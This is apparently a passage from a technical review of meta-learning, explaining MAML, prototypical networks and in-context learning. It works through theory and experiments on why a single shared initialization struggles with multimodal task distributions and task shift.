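# Meta-Learning on Multimodal Task Distributions and Under Task Shift

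## Meta-learning, task distributions and task shift

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from very little data. It suits cases with many related problems but few examples of each, whereas ordinary machine learning fits one model to one problem and needs many examples of it. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics and health care among the fields that use it, since a robot may get only a few demonstrations of a skill and a disease may have few recorded patients.

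A small experiment in *Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning via Task-Aware Modulation* (Vuorio, Sun and colleagues, 2019) illustrates most of the subject. They trained neural networks on randomly drawn curves. Some were sine waves, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a frequency between 0.5 and 2. The others were straight lines, with slope and intercept between −3 and 3. For each new curve, the network was given five points, with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 added to their heights, and had to predict the height at ten other positions.

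Five points are far too few to train a flexible network from scratch, because infinitely many curves pass near them, but they are nearly enough for a learner that already has the right family of curves built in. Three numbers determine one of these sine waves, and two determine a line. The network therefore has to rely on what it learned in earlier training, and it needs different prior knowledge for sine waves than for lines.

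### Tasks and the training objective

Each curve here is a *task*, a learning problem with its own data distribution and its own correct answers. The learner adapts to the five labelled points, called the task's *support set*, and is scored on the ten further points, called the *query set*. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) defines a task $T$ as a probability distribution over pairs $(S, Q)$ of a support set and a query set. Tasks are drawn from a *task distribution* $p(T)$. In the example, this means picking a sine wave or a line and then picking its parameters at random.

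Write $\omega$ for everything a *meta-learner* (the system that trains on many tasks) carries over from one task to the next, and $A_\omega(S)$ for the predictor it produces from a support set. Producing that predictor is *adaptation*. *Meta-training* then looks for

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(S,Q) \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}(A_\omega(S),\, Q)\big].$$

Meta-training samples tasks and draws a support set and a query set from each. The learner adapts to the support set and incurs a loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the query set. Meta-training chooses the $\omega$ with the lowest average loss across tasks, so tasks play the role that single examples play in ordinary training. At *meta-test*, $\omega$ stays fixed and the learner adapts to each new task using only its support set.

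Because the expected loss is an average over tasks drawn from $p(T)$, a meta-learner can achieve a low value by doing very well on tasks that are common under $p(T)$ and badly on rare ones.

### Three families of meta-learner

*Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) follows the usual division of the field into optimization-based, metric-based and model-based methods. All three kinds solve the same problem but differ in what $\omega$ is and how $A_\omega$ works.

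**A learned starting point.** The best-known optimization-based method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Here $\omega$ is a set of initial network parameters $\theta$. For each task $T_i$ in a batch, an inner update takes a gradient step on the support set:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, S_i).$$

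An outer update then moves the starting point itself, using the query loss of the adapted parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta_i';\, Q_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer gradient is with respect to $\theta$, but the loss is evaluated at $\theta_i'$, so the chain rule introduces a factor $I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S_i)$ that contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. When Finn and colleagues left them out, accuracy on a standard image benchmark with one example per class fell only slightly, from 48.70% to 48.07%. Most of the benefit evidently comes from evaluating the gradient after the inner step.

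A network trained with MAML on sine waves alone, then adapted to points from only one half of the input range, still predicted the other half correctly because its starting parameters already encoded the periodic shape. "One learning strategy" therefore means one *shared initialization*: every task starts from the same $\theta$ and has a few gradient steps to reach its own solution. This can be a problem if the solutions for sine waves and lines are far apart.

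**A learned distance between examples.** Prototypical networks, from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, classify by comparison. A network $f_\phi$ maps each input, say a photograph, to a point in a space. Adaptation consists of averaging the support points $S_k$ of each class $k$ into a prototype,

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i),$$

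and the probability that a query $x$ belongs to class $k$ falls with its distance $d$ to that prototype:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_{k'}))}.$$

The method takes no gradient step at meta-test and uses the same map $f_\phi$ and the same distance for every task. If $f_\phi$ puts two species of bird at almost the same point because no training task required telling them apart, averaging the support examples cannot separate them. The method is for classification and does not carry over directly to the example of five points on a curve.

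A recurrent network or a transformer can take the support examples as input, one after another, and output a prediction for the query. It adapts without changing its parameters, which for transformers is usually called *in-context learning*. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) trained transformers from scratch on random linear functions and found that they predicted unseen linear functions about as well as least squares, the optimal estimator in that setting.

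Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out exactly what a much simplified transformer, with one linear attention layer, computes after such training. Given $M$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i \Big).$$

The average in brackets is computed from the task at hand. The matrix $\Gamma$ is learned in meta-training and is close to the covariance of the training inputs when the training sequences are long. So the strategy is one set of weights that computes the update, and in this small model it is stored in $\Gamma$.

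This third family is less limited to a single strategy, because one set of weights in a large sequence model could hold several procedures and choose between them from the examples. A shared initialization doesn't allow such a choice before its first gradient step. On the mixture of sine waves and lines, the version that Vuorio and colleagues built with a recurrent network and no gradient steps had a lower error than MAML.

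### Modes, and a confusing word

A *mode* is a group of similar tasks within a task distribution, separated from other groups, and a distribution with several modes is a *multimodal task distribution*. With $M$ modes it has the form

$$p(T) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\, p_m(T),$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution of tasks inside mode $m$ and $\pi_m$ is the mode's share. The training objective splits in the same way, into a sum of one average loss per mode, each weighted by $\pi_m$. One $\omega$ has to minimize the whole sum, and the minimizer need not be the best choice for any single mode.

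Sine waves and lines are a toy example of a multimodal task distribution. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) gives more practical ones: medical, satellite and everyday images in computer vision, or putting pegs in holes and opening doors in robotics. Modes can be more or less separate. A sine wave with amplitude 0.1 stays within 0.1 of a flat line, and under noise of 0.3, five points are not enough to tell the two apart. In such cases the label "sine" or "line" matters little in practice, and a strategy for one works well enough for the other.

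"Multimodal" has a second and more common meaning in machine learning, where it describes data that mix types such as text, images and sound. *Multimodality in Meta-Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) surveys meta-learning with that kind of data and explicitly excludes work on task distributions with disjoint modes. The two meanings are unrelated. A task distribution can be multimodal even if all the data are photographs, for example when some tasks are about birds and others about aircraft, and tasks that combine photographs with captions may all belong to one mode.

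### Task shift

*Task shift* is a difference between the task distribution at meta-training, $p_{\text{tr}}$, and the one at meta-test, $p_{\text{te}}$. The shift can be mild, changing only the proportions of familiar kinds of task, as when sine waves and lines are equally common in meta-training but nine in ten meta-test tasks are lines. It can also introduce an *unsupported task*, one of a kind that has zero probability under $p_{\text{tr}}$, such as a parabola for a learner trained on sine waves and lines.

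*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) describes task shift as a change in the mechanism that generates the data for new tasks. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes share symptoms, but type 1 comes from impaired insulin production and type 2 from an impaired response to insulin. Training on type 1 may therefore make a learner perform worse on type 2, an effect called *negative transfer*.

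A task can be new without any task shift if it comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Setlur and colleagues drew both their 1,000 training tasks and their test tasks from one distribution of shoe-recognition problems, each defined by a pair of attributes that a shoe might have. Sixteen attribute pairs appeared at meta-test but not in training.

Their more surprising point is that the standard image benchmarks have task shift. In miniImageNet, 64 classes supply the meta-training tasks and a separate set of classes supplies the test tasks. Many researchers had treated the two sets of tasks as samples from one distribution because the classes were divided at random. But each task is a selection of five classes, and dividing classes at random is not the same as dividing tasks at random. Suppose training and test tasks were drawn independently from one larger pool of classes.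 If the pool were small, thousands of training tasks would cover most of it, and some test tasks would reuse those classes. If the pool were large, the training tasks would include far more than 64 classes. The benchmarks fit neither case, so $p_{\text{tr}} \neq p_{\text{te}}$ by construction.

The argument establishes that a shift exists but not how large it is, and the shift between two random halves of one image collection may be small. The shift was still enough to change the ranking of methods. Of the four that Setlur and colleagues compared, prototypical networks ranked first on the shoe tasks and third on miniImageNet, about 1.5 percentage points behind the best.

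### Shift inside a single task

*Covariate shift* can also occur within one task, when the inputs change between the support set and the query set but the rule connecting inputs to answers stays the same. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021) study this as support-query shift in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*. In their illustration, the support images have one kind of distortion, such as grainy noise, and the query images of the same classes have another, such as altered contrast. In the curve example, the five support points would come from the left half of the axis and the query points from the right half.

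Such a mismatch can occur without task shift. If every training task had the same mismatch between its support and query sets, $p_{\text{tr}}$ and $p_{\text{te}}$ could still be identical, and the learner could have trained to handle it. Bennequin and colleagues combine the mismatch with task shift by testing on classes and distortions that were absent from training.

The literature does not use "task shift" consistently. Zhang and colleagues use it only for a change in the functions to be learned. They use "query shift" for a query that follows a different distribution from the other test inputs, and "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs between training and test sequences. Setlur and colleagues define a task to include the distribution of its inputs, so under their definition covariate shift is a form of task shift. The distinction matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues'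 simplified transformer tolerates a wide range of changes in the function but fails when the inputs change, since $\Gamma$ still holds the old covariance.

### Two separate assumptions

Much of meta-learning rests on two assumptions, and the Bayesian version of the method, which Mäkinen and colleagues take as their starting point, has both in a single line. It supposes that the ideal parameters $\phi_t$ of every task $t$ satisfy

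$$\phi_t \mid \theta \;\overset{\text{i.i.d.}}{\sim}\; \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I).$$

The first assumption, that one strategy suits all tasks, follows from giving the prior a single centre $\theta$. The second, that a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, follows from treating tasks as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and using the same prior for the new task.

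Multimodality and task shift can occur separately. Vuorio and colleagues trained and tested on sine waves and lines, which gives two modes and no shift. The original sine-wave experiment of Finn and colleagues had one mode, with phases between 0 and $\pi$. Testing the same network on phases between $\pi$ and $2\pi$ would keep the single mode but put every test task outside the training distribution's support. *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn* (2020) makes the same distinction, treating a multimodal distribution made from a fixed set of datasets as one fixed distribution and coping with an unknown distribution as a harder problem. The review *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023) also has separate sections for multimodal task distributions and out-of-distribution tasks.

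Failures on multimodal task distributions and under task shift interact. If one $\omega$ gave the lowest possible loss on every task, it would also give the lowest average loss under any task proportions, such as when the share of lines rises from half to nine-tenths. When $\omega$ is a compromise between modes, it favours those that were common in training. So a learner that copes badly with several modes is also vulnerable to the mildest kind of task shift, a change in their proportions. Even doing well on every training mode does not guarantee good performance on unsupported tasks, such as fitting a parabola.

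Adding variety to the training tasks also doesn't necessarily make them more similar to the test tasks. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares two ways of choosing training tasks. One gave each task an equal chance, and the other balanced the choice across groups of similar tasks so that near-duplicates came up less often. Performance was more closely related to how similar the training mix was to the test tasks than to how diverse it was.

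## Why one starting point serves separated groups of tasks badly

How much MAML's shared initialization hurts performance depends on how far it is from the tasks' solutions and how much of that distance a few gradient steps can cover. For linear models, both quantities have exact formulas. In many of these calculations, a shared initialization works badly for separated groups of tasks, but in some the separation does not hurt performance.

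### How far each task lies from its start

Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto (2020), in *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning*, analyse tasks where the learner predicts a number $y$ from a vector of inputs $x$ by a weighted sum, $\langle x, w \rangle$. Every task $T$ has ideal weights $w_T$, the ones with the lowest expected loss on that task. The learner sees only $n$ support examples. Write $\hat{\mathcal{L}}(w)$ for the average loss of the weights $w$ on those examples. The learner then chooses

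$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}(w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - \theta\|^2\Big].$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the examples. The second penalizes moving away from the starting point $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking only a few gradient steps from $\theta$ has a similar effect, and the analysis extends to a learner that runs gradient descent from $\theta$.

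Instead of using one $\theta$ for all tasks, Denevi and colleagues let the start depend on *side information* $s$, meaning anything the learner knows about a task before it adapts, such as a description or some extra data points. A function $\tau$ turns $s$ into a start $\tau(s)$, and a common start is the special case where $\tau$ ignores $s$. The analysis then rests on one quantity,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - \tau(s)\|^2,$$

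the mean squared distance from each task's ideal weights to the start it gets.

Suppose the loss is convex in the prediction and changes at most $L$ times as fast as the prediction does, and no input vector is longer than $R$. With a suitable $\lambda$, the *excess risk* (the learner's expected loss minus that of the ideal weights) satisfies

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; \frac{2RL\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

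The proof adds two errors. The first comes from fitting a small sample. The penalty stops any single example from moving the weights much, so the loss on new data exceeds the loss on the support set by at most $2R^2L^2/(\lambda n)$ on average. The second comes from the penalty pulling the weights away from the ideal ones, which adds at most $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_T - \tau(s)\|^2$. A stronger penalty reduces the first error and increases the second. The best balance is $\lambda = 2RL/(\mathrm{Var}(\tau)\sqrt{n})$, which makes each error at most $RL\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)/\sqrt{n}$. When the starting point is far from a task's solution, the learner needs a weak penalty to reach it, and a weak penalty makes the learner more likely to overfit the small sample.

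More support examples can make up for a bad start, but a start twice as far away needs four times as many for the same guarantee, because the bound depends on $\sqrt{n}$.

Minimizing $\mathrm{Var}(\tau)^2$ is a least-squares problem with a simple answer. The best common start is the average of all the ideal weights, $\bar{w} = \mathbb{E}[w_T]$. The best start for side information $s$ is the average over the tasks that come with it, $\tau^*(s) = \mathbb{E}[w_T \mid s]$. The difference between them is

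$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{w})^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\tau^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\,\|\bar{w} - \tau^*(s)\|^2.$$

This is the usual split of variance into within-group and between-group parts. A common start incurs both, but choosing the start from perfect side information removes the between-group part.

In their first example the tasks form $M$ equally common clusters, and the ideal weights in cluster $i$ scatter around a centre $w(i)$. Each cluster also has its own typical inputs, and the side information is a sample of inputs without labels. If the inputs identify the cluster beyond doubt, the gap is at least

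$$\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M}\|w(i) - w(j)\|^2,$$

which equals the mean squared distance of the cluster centres from their common average. The guaranteed gap shrinks if the clusters have similar inputs or the sample is small. With two clusters whose inputs look alike it falls to zero, as it should, since the inputs then give no clue to which start is right.

Their second example has no clusters. The ideal weights scatter around a circle of radius $r$, and $s$ gives the position on the circle. The best common start is the centre of the circle, where there may be no tasks, and the gap is $r^2$. The gap comes from the spread of the solutions, and separate groups are just one common form of spread.

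Denevi and colleagues checked this on 480 simulated tasks with 20 weights and 20 data points each. With one cluster, the common start and the conditional start did equally well. With two clusters, centred on weights of $+4$ and $-4$, the common start was no better than learning every task independently, because the average of the two centres is 0, which is also where the independent learner started. With centres at 8 and 0, the common start moved to 4 and beat independent learning, and the conditional start beat both.

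Other work applies the same argument to different things that tasks might share. In *Conditional Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto (2021) replace the starting point with a matrix that selects useful combinations of the inputs. A single matrix does badly when each cluster needs its own. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies the distance argument to tuning language models on people's preferences between answers. It bounds the mean squared distance from the starting point to a task's solution by the variance of the task gradients divided by the square of the smallest curvature. The bound requires a loss that curves upward in every direction, an assumption that is hard to defend for a whole language model.

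These results are all upper bounds. A larger bound for the common start doesn't prove that it does worse on a given problem, so it helps to calculate one case exactly.

### Two groups on a line

Suppose each task $T$ has a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}h(\theta - w_T)^2$, where $w_T$ is the task's solution and $h$ is the *curvature*, or how steeply the loss rises away from the solution. All tasks have the same curvature. Half the solutions lie around $-5$ and half around $+5$, and each group has standard deviation 1.

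From a common start $\theta$, the mean squared distance to a task's solution is $26 + \theta^2$, where the 26 is the sum of 1 from the spread inside each group and 25 from the distance between groups. The best common start is therefore 0, with a mean squared distance of 26, although almost no task has its solution there. Starting at $+5$ would suit half the tasks very well, but the other half would begin about 10 away, which would raise the mean squared distance to 51. A learner that knows the group and starts at its centre has a mean squared distance of 1.

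By the bound above, the learner with the common start needs 26 times as many support examples as the well-placed learner to have the same guarantee, or 130 if the well-placed learner has five.

A gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to the solution by $1 - \alpha h$. After $K$ steps the mean squared distance is

$$(1 - \alpha h)^{2K}\; \mathbb{E}\,(\theta - w_T)^2.$$

With $\alpha h = 0.1$, five steps multiply the expected squared distance to a task's optimum by about 0.35. It falls from 26 to about 9.1 for the common start, and from 1 to about 0.35 for the start for each group. The difference shrinks, but the ratio stays at 26 after any number of steps. The common start needs 16 steps to get as close as the group starts are before adaptation.

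MAML trains for performance after the inner steps, but this makes no difference here. The distance after adaptation is a fixed fraction of the distance before it, so the same starting point minimizes both, and MAML also ends up at 0.

If the groups are unequal, the best start moves toward the larger one. With nine tasks in ten around $+5$, the best start is 4, and the mean squared distance is 2 for the common group and 82 for the rare one. The average is 10, which looks much better than the 26 for equal groups. But if the proportions are reversed at meta-test, the average from that start rises to 74.

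Leclerc, Miller and Brawand (2026), in *When Does Adaptation Win?*, derived a more general version of this pattern. The gain from $K$ steps is at least $A(1 - e^{-\beta K})$, where $A$ is proportional to the variance of the tasks and $\beta$ is the step size times the smallest curvature. They tested it on simulated quantum processors, where each task is a device with its own noise and gradient descent adjusts the control pulses. Starting from pulses trained for the average device, ten steps raised the fidelity of a gate (how closely it matches the ideal operation) from 0.881 to 0.935. A meta-learned start gave 0.959 before any steps and 0.960 after ten. Part of its advantage may come from their network receiving each device's noise rates as an input.

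### Why a bigger step does not help

If $\alpha h = 1$, the factor in the formula is zero and one step reaches the exact solution from any start, so the common start does as well as the group starts.

Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019) point out in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* that, for a one-parameter linear model, the gradient that trains the starting point is zero when the step size is exactly 1, so MAML learns nothing. With any other step size, one update cannot reach the solution.

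This remedy requires all tasks to have the same curvature. If one task has curvature 1 and another 0.2, the ideal step size for the flatter task is 5. On the steeper task, that step size multiplies the learner's displacement from the solution by $1 - 5 = -4$, so the learner overshoots and ends up four times as far away as it began.

It also requires an exact gradient, and few-shot learning doesn't provide one. Bernacchia (2021), in *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, worked out the effect for linear regression with $p$ parameters and standard Gaussian inputs, which give a curvature of 1. With a gradient estimated from $n$ examples, one step multiplies the mean squared distance by

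$$(1 - \alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\,\frac{p+1}{n}.$$

The first term is the exact-gradient factor from before. The second comes from random differences between small samples and is largest for big steps. Label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds a further $\sigma^2\alpha^2 p/n$, regardless of the starting point.

In the example on the line, with $p = 1$ and five noise-free support points, a step of 1 multiplies the expected error by 0.4. This reduces the error from 26 to 10.4 for the common start and from 1 to 0.4 for the group start. The best step, $1/(1 + (p+1)/n)$ or about 0.71, reduces the errors to 7.4 and 0.29. With either step, the error from the common start remains 26 times the error from the group start.

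Adaptation works much less well when there are more parameters than examples. For $p = 60$ and $n = 20$, sizes that Bernacchia used in simulations, a step of 1 multiplies the mean squared distance by 3.05. The best single step is about 0.25 and removes only a quarter of the squared distance. Further steps on the same examples help only a little, because every gradient in a linear model is a combination of the support inputs, and 20 inputs cover at most 20 of the 60 directions in which the parameters can move. The error in the other 40 directions stays the same as at the starting point.

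### Groups that differ in difficulty

Every task in the example on the line has the same curvature. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2022) let curvature differ between tasks in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, and the conclusion changes. They compare MAML with ordinary joint training, which finds the single set of parameters with the lowest average loss and adapts them only at meta-test.

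In their linear regression setting, the inputs of task $i$ have covariance $\Sigma_i$, which is also the curvature of the task's loss. They call a task *hard* if gradient descent converges slowly on it, which happens when $\Sigma_i$ is small in some direction. Hardness in this sense does not depend on how complicated the task's solution is.

Write $w_i$ for the ideal weights of task $i$. Given unlimited training data, the two methods arrive at

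$$w_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}[\Sigma_i]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_i w_i], \qquad w_{\text{MAML}} = \mathbb{E}[Q_i]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_i w_i],$$

$$Q_i = \Sigma_i (I - \alpha\Sigma_i)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{n}\big(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_i^2)\,\Sigma_i + \Sigma_i^3\big).$$

Both starting points are weighted averages of the tasks' solutions. Joint training weights each task by its curvature, so steep, easy tasks get the most weight. MAML weights each task by the curvature that remains after one adaptation step. An easy task that one step can solve gets almost no weight, so the starting point depends mostly on the hard tasks. The second term of $Q_i$ is the error from estimating the gradient with $n$ examples.

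Suppose a hard task has its solution at 0 and curvature 0.2, an easy task has its solution at 10 and curvature 1, and adaptation uses exact gradients with a step size of 1. Joint training gives the starting point $(0.2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 10)/1.2 \approx 8.33$. From there, one step solves the easy task but only reduces the distance to the hard task's solution from 8.33 to 6.67, which leaves a loss of $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 0.2 \cdot 6.67^2 \approx 4.44$. MAML weights the hard task by $0.2 \cdot 0.8^2 = 0.128$ and the easy task by $1 \cdot 0^2 = 0$, so its starting point is 0. This point already solves the hard task, and one step from it solves the easy one.

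The two solutions are 10 apart, the same distance as the two group centres on the line, yet a single starting point works perfectly for both. Moving the easy task to 1,000 would make no difference to MAML.

This success depends on exact gradients, and it fades quickly without them. For the same two tasks, with Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, the formulas of Collins and colleagues give these values after one step:

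| Support examples | MAML's start | Average loss, MAML | Average loss, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.53 | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 4.37 | 1.41 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 2.24 |
| exact gradient | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |

With five examples, the error of a step toward the easy task's solution grows with the length of the step. MAML therefore has to start near that solution, and its advantage over joint training is about 3%.

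The general result covers many tasks. Half are easy, with solutions around one centre, and half are hard, with solutions around another. Let $R$ be the distance between the two centres in each coordinate and $r_H$ the variance of the hard tasks' solutions. Then the excess risk of joint training divided by that of MAML is about

$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}.$$

MAML starts in the middle of the hard tasks, so its remaining error comes only from their spread, $r_H$. Joint training starts near the easy tasks, so its error also includes the distance term $R^2$. The spread of the easy tasks doesn't appear in either error, because one step solves them from almost any starting point.

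The approximation needs the step size to suit the easy tasks, and their curvature $\rho_E$ and the hard tasks' curvature $\rho_H$ have to satisfy

$$\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\Big(1 - \frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\Big)^2 \gg \frac{d}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. If the curvatures are equal, the left side is zero and MAML has no advantage. It is also close to zero if the hard tasks are extremely flat, because then almost any parameters give them a low loss and neither method needs to attend to them. The left side can never exceed $4/27$, which it reaches when $\rho_H$ is a third of $\rho_E$. So even in the best case $n$ has to be many times larger than $7d$. Few-shot learning with a neural network is nowhere near that if $d$ counts every parameter. Collins and colleagues reply that the effective dimension of realistic data can be much smaller, which is plausible, but their theory doesn't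 establish how much smaller.

They argue from this result that gradient-based meta-learning can help when only the hard tasks' solutions are close together, whereas earlier theoretical work held that all the tasks' solutions had to be. But with several modes, MAML's single starting point can serve only one hard group, though it can serve any number of easy groups given enough support examples. Two hard groups at $-5$ and $+5$ would make $r_H$ large and bring back the problem seen on the line.

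Equal hardness also helps explain a strange result in Bernacchia's paper, where all tasks have the same input distribution and hence the same curvature. With a very large number of training tasks, the final loss didn't depend on the inner step size used in meta-training, so training with no inner step would have worked as well. With limited tasks and more parameters than query examples, the best inner step size in meta-training was negative, meaning that the inner update should have made the loss worse. At meta-test, the best step size was always positive.

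The evidence on the effect of task hardness is weaker for neural networks. Collins and colleagues proved that MAML favours the harder task when a two-layer network is trained on two tasks. Their proof applies only when the starting point is close to both tasks' solutions, so it does not cover widely separated groups.

Collins and colleagues also ran image experiments on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. An easy task was to tell apart five characters from different alphabets, and a hard task was to tell apart five from the same alphabet. The learner had one example of each character. When the hard tasks came from five training alphabets and five test alphabets, MAML classified 81.2% of the characters correctly on new hard tasks. When there was just one hard alphabet for training (Sanskrit) and one for testing (Bengali), it reached 95.4%. Joint training stayed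 between 45% and 49% on hard tasks in both cases. This fits the prediction that MAML gains more when the hard tasks are close together. But the test alphabets changed too, and Bengali may have been easier than the other four. Joint training was also a weak baseline here, since they cite work in which networks trained without an inner loop, as ordinary classifiers over all the classes, matched MAML.

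A second experiment varied how often hard tasks came up in training. Each hard task was to sort small photographs into 20 classes from one example per class, where guessing gives 5% accuracy. When hard tasks made up 99% of training, MAML beat joint training on new hard tasks by 12.2 percentage points (21.7% against 9.5%). When they made up 1%, its lead was 3.6 points. A mode's share of training therefore matters even for a method that favours hard tasks.

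### What depth changes

In linear theory, the effect of a gradient step is fixed in advance, but a deep network can learn that effect. Arnold and colleagues show this with a two-parameter example. They replace the model $\hat{y} = cx$ with $\hat{y} = abx$, which can represent the same functions. One of MAML's solutions for this model is $a = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, $b = 0$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. For a new task whose correct slope is $w$, one gradient step leaves $a$ unchanged, because its gradient is multiplied by $b = 0$, and moves $b$ to $\sqrt{\alpha}\,w$. The product $ab$ is then exactly $w$, for any task and any step size.

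With exact gradients, this model would also solve both groups on the line in one step from one start. The extra parameter lets meta-training choose the effective step, here $\alpha a^2$, but it cannot make up for having few examples. With five noise-free examples, the best effective step from $b = 0$ is 0.71 as before, and the mean squared distance is again 7.4, compared with 0.29 for a learner that starts in the right group.

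They found a similar effect in real networks. Linear classifiers trained with MAML on image benchmarks did barely better than chance, and adding linear layers, which leave the set of possible classifiers unchanged, greatly improved them. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, two extra linear layers also raised the accuracy of a network with two convolutional layers from 62.2% to 66.1% in tasks with five classes and five examples per class. The gain was 3.5 points with four convolutional layers and 0.6 with six. They conclude that the upper layers of a deep network act as a learned optimizer for the lower ones, and that a network with enough layers benefits little from extra ones.

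A nonlinear network has even more freedom. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) proves that a sufficiently deep network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can approximate any learning algorithm with one gradient step from a single starting point. The squared distance between solutions therefore does not limit what one starting point can achieve, since its weights could encode one way of responding to sine waves and another for lines. But the proof shows only that such weights exist, possibly in a very deep network, not that meta-training finds them. On the mixture of sine waves and lines, MAML's error was higher than a recurrent network's, so meta-training evidently did not find them in that case.

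The number of inner steps also matters in practice. In *Gradient-EM Bayesian Meta-learning* (2020), MAML needed more than one inner step to fit sine waves even when the data had no noise and the frequencies covered a narrow range. In *Navigating High Dimensional Concept Space with Metalearning* (2025), taking ten inner steps instead of one improved accuracy by 5 to 8% on simple concepts and by 15 to 20% on complex ones, where the loss surface was rougher.

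Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens*, argue that no fixed number of inner steps suits every task. They trained MAML with one inner step on sets of image tasks scored for complexity. The learner underfitted on a complex set, where test accuracy was low but still rising, and overfitted on a simple one. The comparison is flawed because they enlarged only the complex sets with altered copies of the images, and extra data by itself makes overfitting less likely. The extra data is less likely to explain the underfitting, which agrees with the results on sine waves and concepts.

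More inner steps take more computing time and memory, since standard MAML has to differentiate through each of them. In *Manifold meta-learning for reduced-complexity neural system identification* (2025), these demands limited MAML to ten inner steps, and meta-training still took 3.3 days. The paper gives this limit, along with light tuning, as a possible reason for MAML's weaker results. With language models, the number of steps can be even smaller. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes training a model so that one gradient step on a single demonstration prepares it for a related question.

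*Meta-LSQ* (2026) replaces the inner gradient steps with one regularized least-squares solve per task over a fixed set of random wave-shaped functions, so it has no learned starting point that could be far from a task. Meta-training adjusts only two or three numbers that describe those functions, and all tasks share them.

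## What experiments show when one learner is trained on several kinds of task

In linear models, a single starting point does worst when the groups of tasks are equally hard and far apart. Deep networks can escape that limit in principle, so experiments are needed to measure how much sharing a starting point hurts them. Vuorio and colleagues compared one MAML learner trained on every mode with a set of MAML learners each trained on a single mode. At meta-test, they gave each task to the learner trained on its true mode. This baseline, called Multi-MAML, uses the task's true mode, which the single learner has to infer from the support set, so the paper treats it as an upper bound for MAML.

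### Fitting curves

The two-mode mixture contains the sine waves and lines from the first section. The three-mode mixture adds shallow parabolas, and the five-mode mixture adds V-shaped curves and S-shaped hyperbolic tangents. Every learner had a network with four layers of 100 units, received five noisy points and took five gradient steps. The scores are mean squared errors over 25,000 test tasks from each family.

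| Families of curves | One MAML learner | One MAML learner per family |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.085 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 1.231 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 1.668 | 1.082 |

The single learner's error was 2.5 times the specialists' error with two families of curves and 1.5 times with five. Both errors rose by about the same amount as families were added, which suggests that the new curves were harder, not that sharing one learner did more harm. Since every family has equal weight, the parabola specialist must have had an error of about 1.27.

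*Toward Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Vuorio, Sun and colleagues, 2018), an early version of this work, also reports the errors before any gradient step. On sine waves and lines they were nearly equal, at 15.9 for the single learner and 16.3 for the specialists. Predicting zero everywhere would give about 16.1 on these curves. The specialists did not begin with a better guess because both families average out to zero. Their advantage appeared only during the five gradient steps, so it must come from how their weights respond to a gradient. In the one-parameter example of the previous section, by contrast, each group's starting point was already closer to its tasks before adaptation.

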